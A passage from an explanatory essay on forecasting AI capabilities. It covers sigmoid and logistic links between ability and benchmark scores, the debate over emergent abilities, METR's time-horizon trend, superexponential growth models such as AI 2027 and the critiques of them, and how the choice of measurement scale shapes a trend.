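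The slope depends partly on how the test's designers chose the questions. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive to ability within a narrow range. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

Conversely, a steadily rising index doesn't prove that ability will never level off. The ECI scale has no maximum, but models' scores on it could still stop rising. A forecaster looking for a real slowdown needs tests that the best models still partly fail. Shrinking gains on many such tests at once would be a sign that ability is levelling off. Some forecasters fit sigmoids to time horizons, which also have no maximum, so a sigmoid fitted to them can only be a growth law.

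### From ability to score in two steps

To separate the two roles, the forecaster first extends a trend in ability, then uses a sigmoid to turn the predicted ability into a score.

Early S-curve models used training compute or pretraining loss as a proxy for ability. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Owen (2024) fitted sigmoids linking estimated loss to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarises Owen's result as showing that scores are moderately predictable from compute, and notes that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

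Compute is an awkward common scale because developers differ in how much ability they get from it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured ability from test results instead. They gathered the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, then looked for the weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences among models. A single combination accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 percent. With one combination, S, the method is:

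S = u·log(C) + v

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w·S + z

C is training compute and s is the score on the task of interest. The constants u and v differ between model families, while w and z are the same for all families. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of the score, and solving for s gives a logistic curve. Within each family, the main measure of ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

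Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well and were much better than predictions from compute alone. When fitted to clearly weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents.

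These results are stronger evidence for the link from ability to score than for the forecast of ability. The team predicted a strong model's score on a new task from that model's actual results on the common benchmarks. Someone forecasting when models would reach a given score would have had to predict those benchmark results too.

The statistical model behind the ECI, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, uses a logistic link function, with A for a model's ability and D and k for a benchmark's difficulty and slope:

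s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Models with no benchmark in common can share a scale because other models' results connect the benchmarks. Since the scale has no natural unit, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and a newer Bayesian version of the fit gives a 90 percent interval for each model except those two.

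The fit uses neither release dates nor compute figures, so it doesn't force ability to follow a smooth trend. Even so, the best models' ability has risen roughly linearly over time, and across models ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Epoch finds that the top score has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models without this training gained 6 points a year.

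Forecasting a date then takes little arithmetic. If the best model has an ability of 161, and a new benchmark has a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.1, the model should score about 20 percent. A score of 80 percent requires an ability of about 189, 28 points higher. Gaining those points would take two years at 14 points a year and more than four and a half years at 6.

The benchmark's constants are uncertain too. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero, which would make the forecast dates too late. They also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores about as well. The two functions give quite different dates near the top of a test. If both have ARC-AGI's slope at the midpoint and ability rises by 14 points a year, the straight line takes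 eight months to go from 50 to 100 percent, while the sigmoid takes 19 months to go from 50 to 99 percent.

A single ability number also hides specialisation. Several Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. This weakens forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because a model trained mainly for biology or hacking could cross a danger threshold while its general index stayed unremarkable.

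### Why smooth progress can look like a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, forecasters can't foresee them by fitting a curve to earlier scores.

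Simple arithmetic accounts for some of these jumps. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error makes it fail the task. If errors are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n. In the table, the task has 30 steps and each generation of models has half the error rate per step of the one before.

| Generation | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
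|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 21% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.375% | 83% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first generation would probably score zero and the second about 4. The scores stay near zero for two generations and then surge. An analyst who also recorded accuracy on each step can predict the surge from the first few generations, because errors halve every time.

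Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps come from the choice of measure, particularly all-or-nothing scoring, and that measures giving partial credit show gradual improvement. Ruan and colleagues add that with only five models spread over a huge range of scale, even a smooth sigmoid can look like a jump. Using dozens of models, they found smooth curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply from the results of models that did only slightly better than chance.

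*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one that learns the skill and one that doesn't. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This threshold exists under any scoring rule, but one specially constructed problem is little evidence of how often practical abilities depend on such thresholds.

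All-or-nothing scores also matter for forecasts of danger, even if Schaeffer's team is right. An attacker gains little from a break-in that fails at step 29 of 30, so the number of successful attacks can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. The useful lesson of the 2023 paper is that evaluators should measure the steps as well as the whole task, because the warning may show up there first. Forecasting a date from step accuracy still requires knowing roughly how many steps an attack takes. At 97.5 percent accuracy per step, a model completes 60 percent of 20-step tasks but only 36 percent of 40-step ones. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will complete more of both.

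### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Every method so far relies on scores following some regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, had scores that fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend or shot up suddenly.

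The 39 percent figure applies only to linear fits. Lourie and colleagues note that a sigmoid describes the tasks with sudden gains better than a line does, so the share of tasks that follow some smooth curve is higher. But such a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part, so early scores on those tasks are of little help in forecasting later ones.

Some of the irregularity in benchmark scores comes from the experimental setup rather than the abilities being tested. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

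Loss may not contain enough information to predict benchmark scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that linking loss to scores with a logistic curve assumes both that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the relationship is logistic. Machine translation is a counterexample to the first assumption, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that loss can keep falling while translations get worse.

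Krajewski and colleagues replied to the pessimists in December 2025 by dropping the intermediate step. They predicted scores directly from training compute C:

−ln(Q) = A / C^a

Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and A and a are constants for each benchmark. This curve is also S-shaped. The success rate on a task of n steps, each completed correctly with probability p, would follow this curve if the error rate per step fell as a power law in compute, because −ln(p^n) is close to n times the error rate when errors are rare. Krajewski's team does not itself propose a mechanism.

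The team fitted the equation to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than 4 for two-step methods that first predicted a form of loss. The team attributes the difference to compounding, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a two-step logistic curve fitted the smaller models better than a broken power law did but extrapolated worse. Pimpale and colleagues have also compared six forecasting methods, some with one step and some with two.

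This is good evidence that many familiar benchmarks are predictable over small increases in compute, but it doesn't overturn the finding of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski's team tested twelve popular benchmarks with a single training recipe and a fixed ratio of data to model size. They left results less than five points above chance out of their fits, and found that extrapolation was reliable only above a level of compute that differed by task. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase is little more than a year's growth. Results for a dangerous ability that today's models barely show would be excluded by the five-point rule, and reliable extrapolation may require much more compute.

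Average scores over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In a pilot study, Krajewski and colleagues predicted the mean of ten benchmarks to within about 1.2 points. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several other studies in which averages were more predictable than many individual scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), mean accuracy on five tasks, plotted against loss, fell on one curve for models of different sizes trained in different ways. For harder tasks, where accuracy was close to chance, the paper measured how well models predicted the correct answer's text. Single tasks can still be irregular despite these results. Averaging suits a forecast of general progress, but a danger threshold usually concerns one ability, and the average can conceal a jump in it.

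In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues were more optimistic about loss in *Small-Scale Experiments*, though they repeated the 39 percent figure. They rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. They add that better measures reduce the irregularity on individual tasks but don't remove it. A laboratory can easily keep pretraining data the same across its own experiments, but that condition is hard to meet in a forecast covering several years. Patel and Han found that better data was the largest source of efficiency gains from 2019 to 2025, so a link between loss and scores fitted to one generation of models may not hold for the next.

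## Exponential and faster growth in task length

A time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster can extrapolate its growth without guessing a ceiling. The difficult part is deciding whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace or double faster and faster.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method for METR in five steps.

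1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first suite had 170, from picking out a shell script among four files, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code, which takes eight hours.
2. Time people on them. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without a human time, researchers estimated one.
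3. Run the AI model about eight times on each task, with software that lets it use tools, and count each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks that give partial scores, the pass mark reflects human performance.
4. Fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. Plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line.

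The curve in the fourth step is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants fitted to each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h / 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of 110 minutes. If its β were 0.86, it would complete 80 percent of 22-minute tasks and 22 percent of eight-hour tasks.

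This logistic curve is only a link function. The growth law enters in the fifth step, where the straight line makes growth exponential.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

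### The seven-month trend

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports original estimates of the doubling time as 212 days for the 50 percent horizon and 213 days for the 80 percent horizon. A later revision of these estimates, which included o3, gave 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to almost two hours over six years.

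Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated, which raises the trend line without making it steeper.

The line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.98), but a high R² is weak evidence of a constant doubling time. For example, if twelve hypothetical models were released at equal intervals and the pace of improvement rose steadily to three times its initial rate, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons would still have an R² of about 0.98, with no measurement noise.

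A better test compares the exponential with other curves. METR fitted a straight line and a hyperbolic curve to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and reports that the exponential fitted much better than either. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the curve's ceiling is almost arbitrary. The slope barely changed when Kwa and colleagues varied the task weighting and the fitting method.

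Kwa and colleagues then extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work. Their central estimate for when models would reach it was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. The trend among models from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a date of 2027, or even late 2026. The interval assumed that the trend would not change, but they wrote that future changes in the trend, together with doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, made up most of their uncertainty.

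The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Because 80 percent horizons were about a quarter as long as 50 percent horizons in the original data, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* calculates that models reach 80 percent success on a task two doublings, or 14 months, after they reach 50 percent. The delay stays at 14 months only if growth is exponential, and it shrinks if each doubling is faster than the last.

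### A faster trend that is harder to measure

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but suggested that a one-time bump from o3 could explain the difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

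| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, 170-task suite | Doubling time, 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows little of the new tasks' effect, because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, changing the task suite alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who finds a bend in the trend therefore has to rule out the change in tasks as its cause.

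The new suite also had too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

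METR responded with a new set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. An exponential trend on tasks that a program can check may not hold for research that can't be scored automatically.

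Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the growth trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift all the horizons up or down together by a factor of 2.3, which would not change the slope of the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the slope and that ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people's shorter times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the growth in the longest horizons. These results also don't settle whether human working time is a sound scale for AI ability.

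### The mathematics of shrinking doublings

Forecasters usually define faster-than-exponential growth in one of two ways, which turn out to give the same curve.

Under the first definition, each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D₀ months, the second takes D₀(1 − α), the third D₀(1 − α)², and so on. These terms form a geometric series, so n doublings take:

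t = D₀ · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches D₀/α. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and α = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving the equation for n and putting the result into H = H₀·2^n gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − αt/D₀)^k, where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

The second definition starts from the hyperbolic curve in the first section, H = a/(T − t)^k, which becomes infinite at T. The horizon doubles whenever the time left until T shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), so each doubling is shorter than the last by the fraction 1 − 2^(−1/k). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before when k = 1, and 10 percent less time when k = 6.6. Setting T = D₀/α turns the second formula into the first.

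The time left before the curve becomes infinite is therefore the length of the next doubling divided by α. If the next doubling takes four months, a curve with α = 0.1 becomes infinite in 40 months and one with α = 0.05 in 80 months. The current length of the horizon does not affect either date.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without the horizon ever becoming infinite. For example, if the annual growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola, which is finite at every date. "Superexponential" therefore covers many curves, and a forecaster who uses the word still has to specify which curve they mean.

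### Why growth might keep speeding up

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth relies on AI systems doing AI research. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon makes research s times as fast, but the next doubling requires q times as much research because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Each doubling then takes q/s times as long as the one before. If s is 1.25 and q is 1.125, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If s equals q, growth is exponential. If s is less than q, growth slows down even though AI is helping.

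METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on inside access to the company, provides some direct evidence on AI's contribution. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

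Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that the current labour speedup is about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

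A doubled pace could be a move from one steady doubling time to a shorter one, which would still be exponential growth. The hyperbola requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the report was convincing evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from mattering much, but the shortage could still limit progress later. In the terms above, s may have been large recently and still fall below q.

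Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that longer tasks may add fewer new skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that going from week-long to year-long tasks might therefore be about twice as easy as going from hour-long to week-long tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and if each doubling is 10 percent easier than the last, the difficulty falls by almost half over six doublings. But there is little evidence for the underlying intuition.

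Taken to its extreme, the same reasoning implies that a model can have an unlimited horizon with only finite skill. Suppose that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of r per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−rt), and its 50 percent horizon is 0.69/r hours. If training halves the rate every six months, the horizon doubles every six months, and growth is exponential. Suppose instead that the rate starts at 0.5 an hour and falls by 0.1 every year, as the model gets better at noticing and repairing its errors. The horizon starts at 1.4 hours, reaches 6.9 hours after four years and becomes infinite after five. This growth follows a hyperbola with k = 1, and it requires only that the fatal-error rate fall steadily to zero.

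The weak point is the assumption that the rate reaches zero. Even skilled people succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR scores a model on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person. As long as success keeps falling with length, the horizon is finite. The *AI 2027* forecasters conceded this about their own argument, but added that horizons might still become extremely long. A finite horizon of that length could be enough to cross a danger threshold.

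### The *AI 2027* model and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they defended it as plausible using a simulation of when companies would have a "superhuman coder". *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* describes this as a system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its author, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reconstructed the simulation's equations from the published code.

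The simpler of the two methods started from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, set the horizon that would count as superhuman coding at a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. Each gave about 40 percent probability to an exponential and about 40 percent to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The simulation then separately adjusted both curves for AI speeding up research, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially.

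The next table leaves out that allowance and shows how many months each curve takes from the same starting point. It counts a month as 167 working hours.

| Threshold | Exponential | Doublings 5% shorter | Doublings 10% shorter | Doublings 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 36 | 29 | 24 |
| 10 years | 73 | 51 | 37 | 28 |
| 10,000 years | 118 | 67 | 42 | 30 |
| Infinite | never | 90 | 45 | 30 |

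Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of 80 about the task length required for a superhuman coder. That disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential, but by only about eight months on the 10 percent curve. Raising the threshold to a thousand times the higher estimate adds only five more months on the 10 percent curve.

Titotal's central objection is that once a forecaster picks this curve, an early date follows almost regardless of the starting horizon and the threshold. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings lower, which would delay an exponential by more than 13 years. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original simulation also treated the 10 percent figure as certain, despite its influence on the result. It varied the first doubling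 time, with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite point anywhere from 25 to 90 months after the start. Much of the apparent uncertainty about when superhuman coders would arrive was therefore uncertainty about the first doubling time in an assumed equation.

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable constants. One had shrinking doublings and the other did not become infinite at any date. They matched the data almost equally well, yet by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The fitted reduction on the first curve was 8.4 percent per doubling, so the assumed 10 percent was not a strange value. The data simply couldn't show that this was the right kind of curve.

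When titotal ran the extra allowance for AI research backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in early 2025 than in 2022. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent. With the allowance included, the median superexponential curve didn't match the historical horizons.

The authors preferred their second method, which first estimated when models would match the best people on a set of machine-learning tasks and then added time to close the remaining gaps in ability. titotal replied that this method still used the horizon model for part of the forecast, so the same objections applied, though less strongly.

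The authors accepted several corrections and offered titotal a $500 reward, but they did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusions. They defended publishing an imperfect model on the grounds that it exposed their reasoning and gave others something to improve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is over how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal's demands sometimes went too far. That defence works for small mismatches with old data, but it doesn't answer the objection about the infinite date, which would apply even if the curve had fitted perfectly.

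Lifland's revision of June 2025 treated the reduction per doubling as uncertain. The group later built a new AI Futures Model, in which horizons still play a large role and slower growth in compute and staff can hold back progress. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledged an error in a horizon graph that the group had circulated with the scenario. It also compared the old and new models' paths at the original scenario's speed. For the end of 2026, the old model gave an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, while the new one gave about a year. The models therefore differ roughly seventeenfold on the measurement that should confirm the forecast for 2027, even though they agree on the forecast itself.

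### The case for a plain exponential

A hyperbola has three constants to estimate, one more than an exponential. In early 2025 METR had only about a dozen leading models to fit, and titotal, who counted eleven points, agreed with its decision not to use anything more complicated than an exponential. With so few points, the third constant mostly fits noise, and small changes in it make a difference of years to the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

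Besides its simplicity, an exponential is a reasonable choice because inputs have grown steadily. If compute grows fivefold a year and horizons double every seven months, the horizon rises as roughly the 0.74th power of compute. Under that power law, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in the horizon. If compute growth fell to a doubling each year and nothing else changed, the horizon would take 16 months to double. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend and the automation of AI research to speed it up, so a plain exponential is also a rough compromise between the two. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributed the recent speedup to rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizable share of the compute budget.

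METR's later figures are evidence against a constant seven-month doubling time. The doubling time for models released since 2024 is less than half that of the whole series, whereas a constant pace would make the two about equal. But a switch to a faster exponential would explain this pattern as well as a hyperbola would. METR's November update doesn't settle which is right, because it added new tasks, and changing the tasks can by itself change the slope of the trend.

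New results will only slowly show which of the two curves fits better. If the doubling time starts at four months, an exponential gives 3 doublings in the next year, and a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last gives 3.4. That difference is small compared with the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. After two years, the curves differ by almost three doublings.

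## How the unit of measurement changes the shape of a trend

Exponential and hyperbolic curves both describe growth measured in hours of human working time. On other scales, the same AI models improve along different curves. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizons grew exponentially. The two trends are consistent because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another.

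### How a straight line becomes an acceleration

Suppose that an index rises by 14 points a year and that every 7 points double the time horizon. The horizon then doubles every six months. If x is the number of points gained since the start and H₀ is the starting horizon, the conversion from index to horizon is:

log₂(H/H₀) = x/7

A slight upward bend in this conversion would add a term such as x²/980. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and compares the straight conversion with upward and downward bends of the same size.

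| Year | Points gained | Horizon, straight conversion | Horizon, upward bend | Horizon, downward bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 14 | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2 | 28 | 16 hours | 28 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 64 hours | 223 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 | 56 | 256 hours | 2,353 hours | 28 hours |

The index rises equally fast in all three cases. With the upward bend, the doubling time shortens from 5.5 months in the first year to 3.5 months in the fourth, so the horizon grows superexponentially, whereas the downward bend lengthens the doubling time to 20 months. After one year, either bend has moved the horizon by 15 percent or less. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the usual error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, so nobody would notice such a bend at first. If the horizon became infinite at some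 finite value of the index, the same steady progress would produce a hyperbola.

Part of the dispute over superexponential growth is therefore about how ability converts into hours. Assuming a conversion and fitting ability directly doesn't settle the dispute either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, models ability over time with a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. The forecasts depend heavily on which of these is used, and METR's data give little reason to prefer one over the others.

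### Whether capability has a natural scale

Some critics argue that general capability has no natural scale. Anyone who calls progress steady or accelerating assumes that one unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as one degree does on a thermometer. No AI measure is known to work this way. Going from 40 to 50 percent on a benchmark may take more or less skill than going from 50 to 60. The spacing of points on a latent index depends on the analyst's choice of link function. An hour is a genuine unit, but it measures how long people took to do the tasks rather than the AI's capability.

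Treating capability as proportional to hours gives odd results. METR first estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and in March METR (2026) estimated 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. By that measure, the update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added about 1.3 doublings to the 13 that separate Opus 4.5 from GPT-2. The logarithmic description seems more sensible, but the measurements don't show that it is correct.

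Some claims about a trend stay true however much an analyst stretches or squeezes the scale, as long as the order of values stays the same. These include the ranking of models and the date when a model first passed a fixed level, such as the ability of a particular earlier model. The lag between two developers in months also stays the same, because it is measured along the time axis. A complete halt in progress appears on every scale, because a best score that nobody beats is always a flat line.

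Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the scale used to measure it, and so does whether one model is "twice as capable" as another. A sudden bend in a trend is a partial exception, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same number. The bend therefore remains, and the ratio between the slopes is unchanged. OpenAI's pretraining loss appears to have such a bend in February 2026, and the Epoch index does not. If that bend is real, no smooth conversion can turn one measure into the other, so they must measure partly different things.

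The critics are right about acceleration, but forecasts of dangerous capabilities are mostly about when models will cross a fixed level, which needs no natural unit. The scale still matters because forecasters tend to extend the simplest curve on whatever scale they use, so if they prefer straight lines, choosing a scale also means choosing a functional form. If a horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, a straight line in log hours reaches 16 hours one year later, while a straight line in hours takes four years.

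The criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is two years of progress in one year. Whether progress has met the threshold depends on which scale the company uses when it calls the earlier rate steady.

### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026 two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They let the data determine the conversion from time to difficulty:

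ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and α is the ability of one AI. The constant β and the function f are the same for every AI. METR's assumption makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve built from smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, which means that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

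Suppose the horizon doubles every month inside the flat region and every six months outside it. Models would go from 2 to 30 minutes in about four months, then need almost two years to go from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, which is also a fifteenfold increase. A chart of horizons would show fast growth followed by a slowdown even if ability rose at a constant rate.

A flexible curve always fits old data at least as well as a straight line, so the useful test is how well it predicts tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They tried two versions of the spline model. The fuller one also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the tendency of one AI's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60 percent of sets of attempts should have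 been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 scores.

Much of the improvement came from AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their horizons in the reanalysis fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the splines nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes the middle of METR's chart much more than its recent end.

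Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also plotted the ability numbers, α, without converting them into hours. The rescaled numbers matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of task length.

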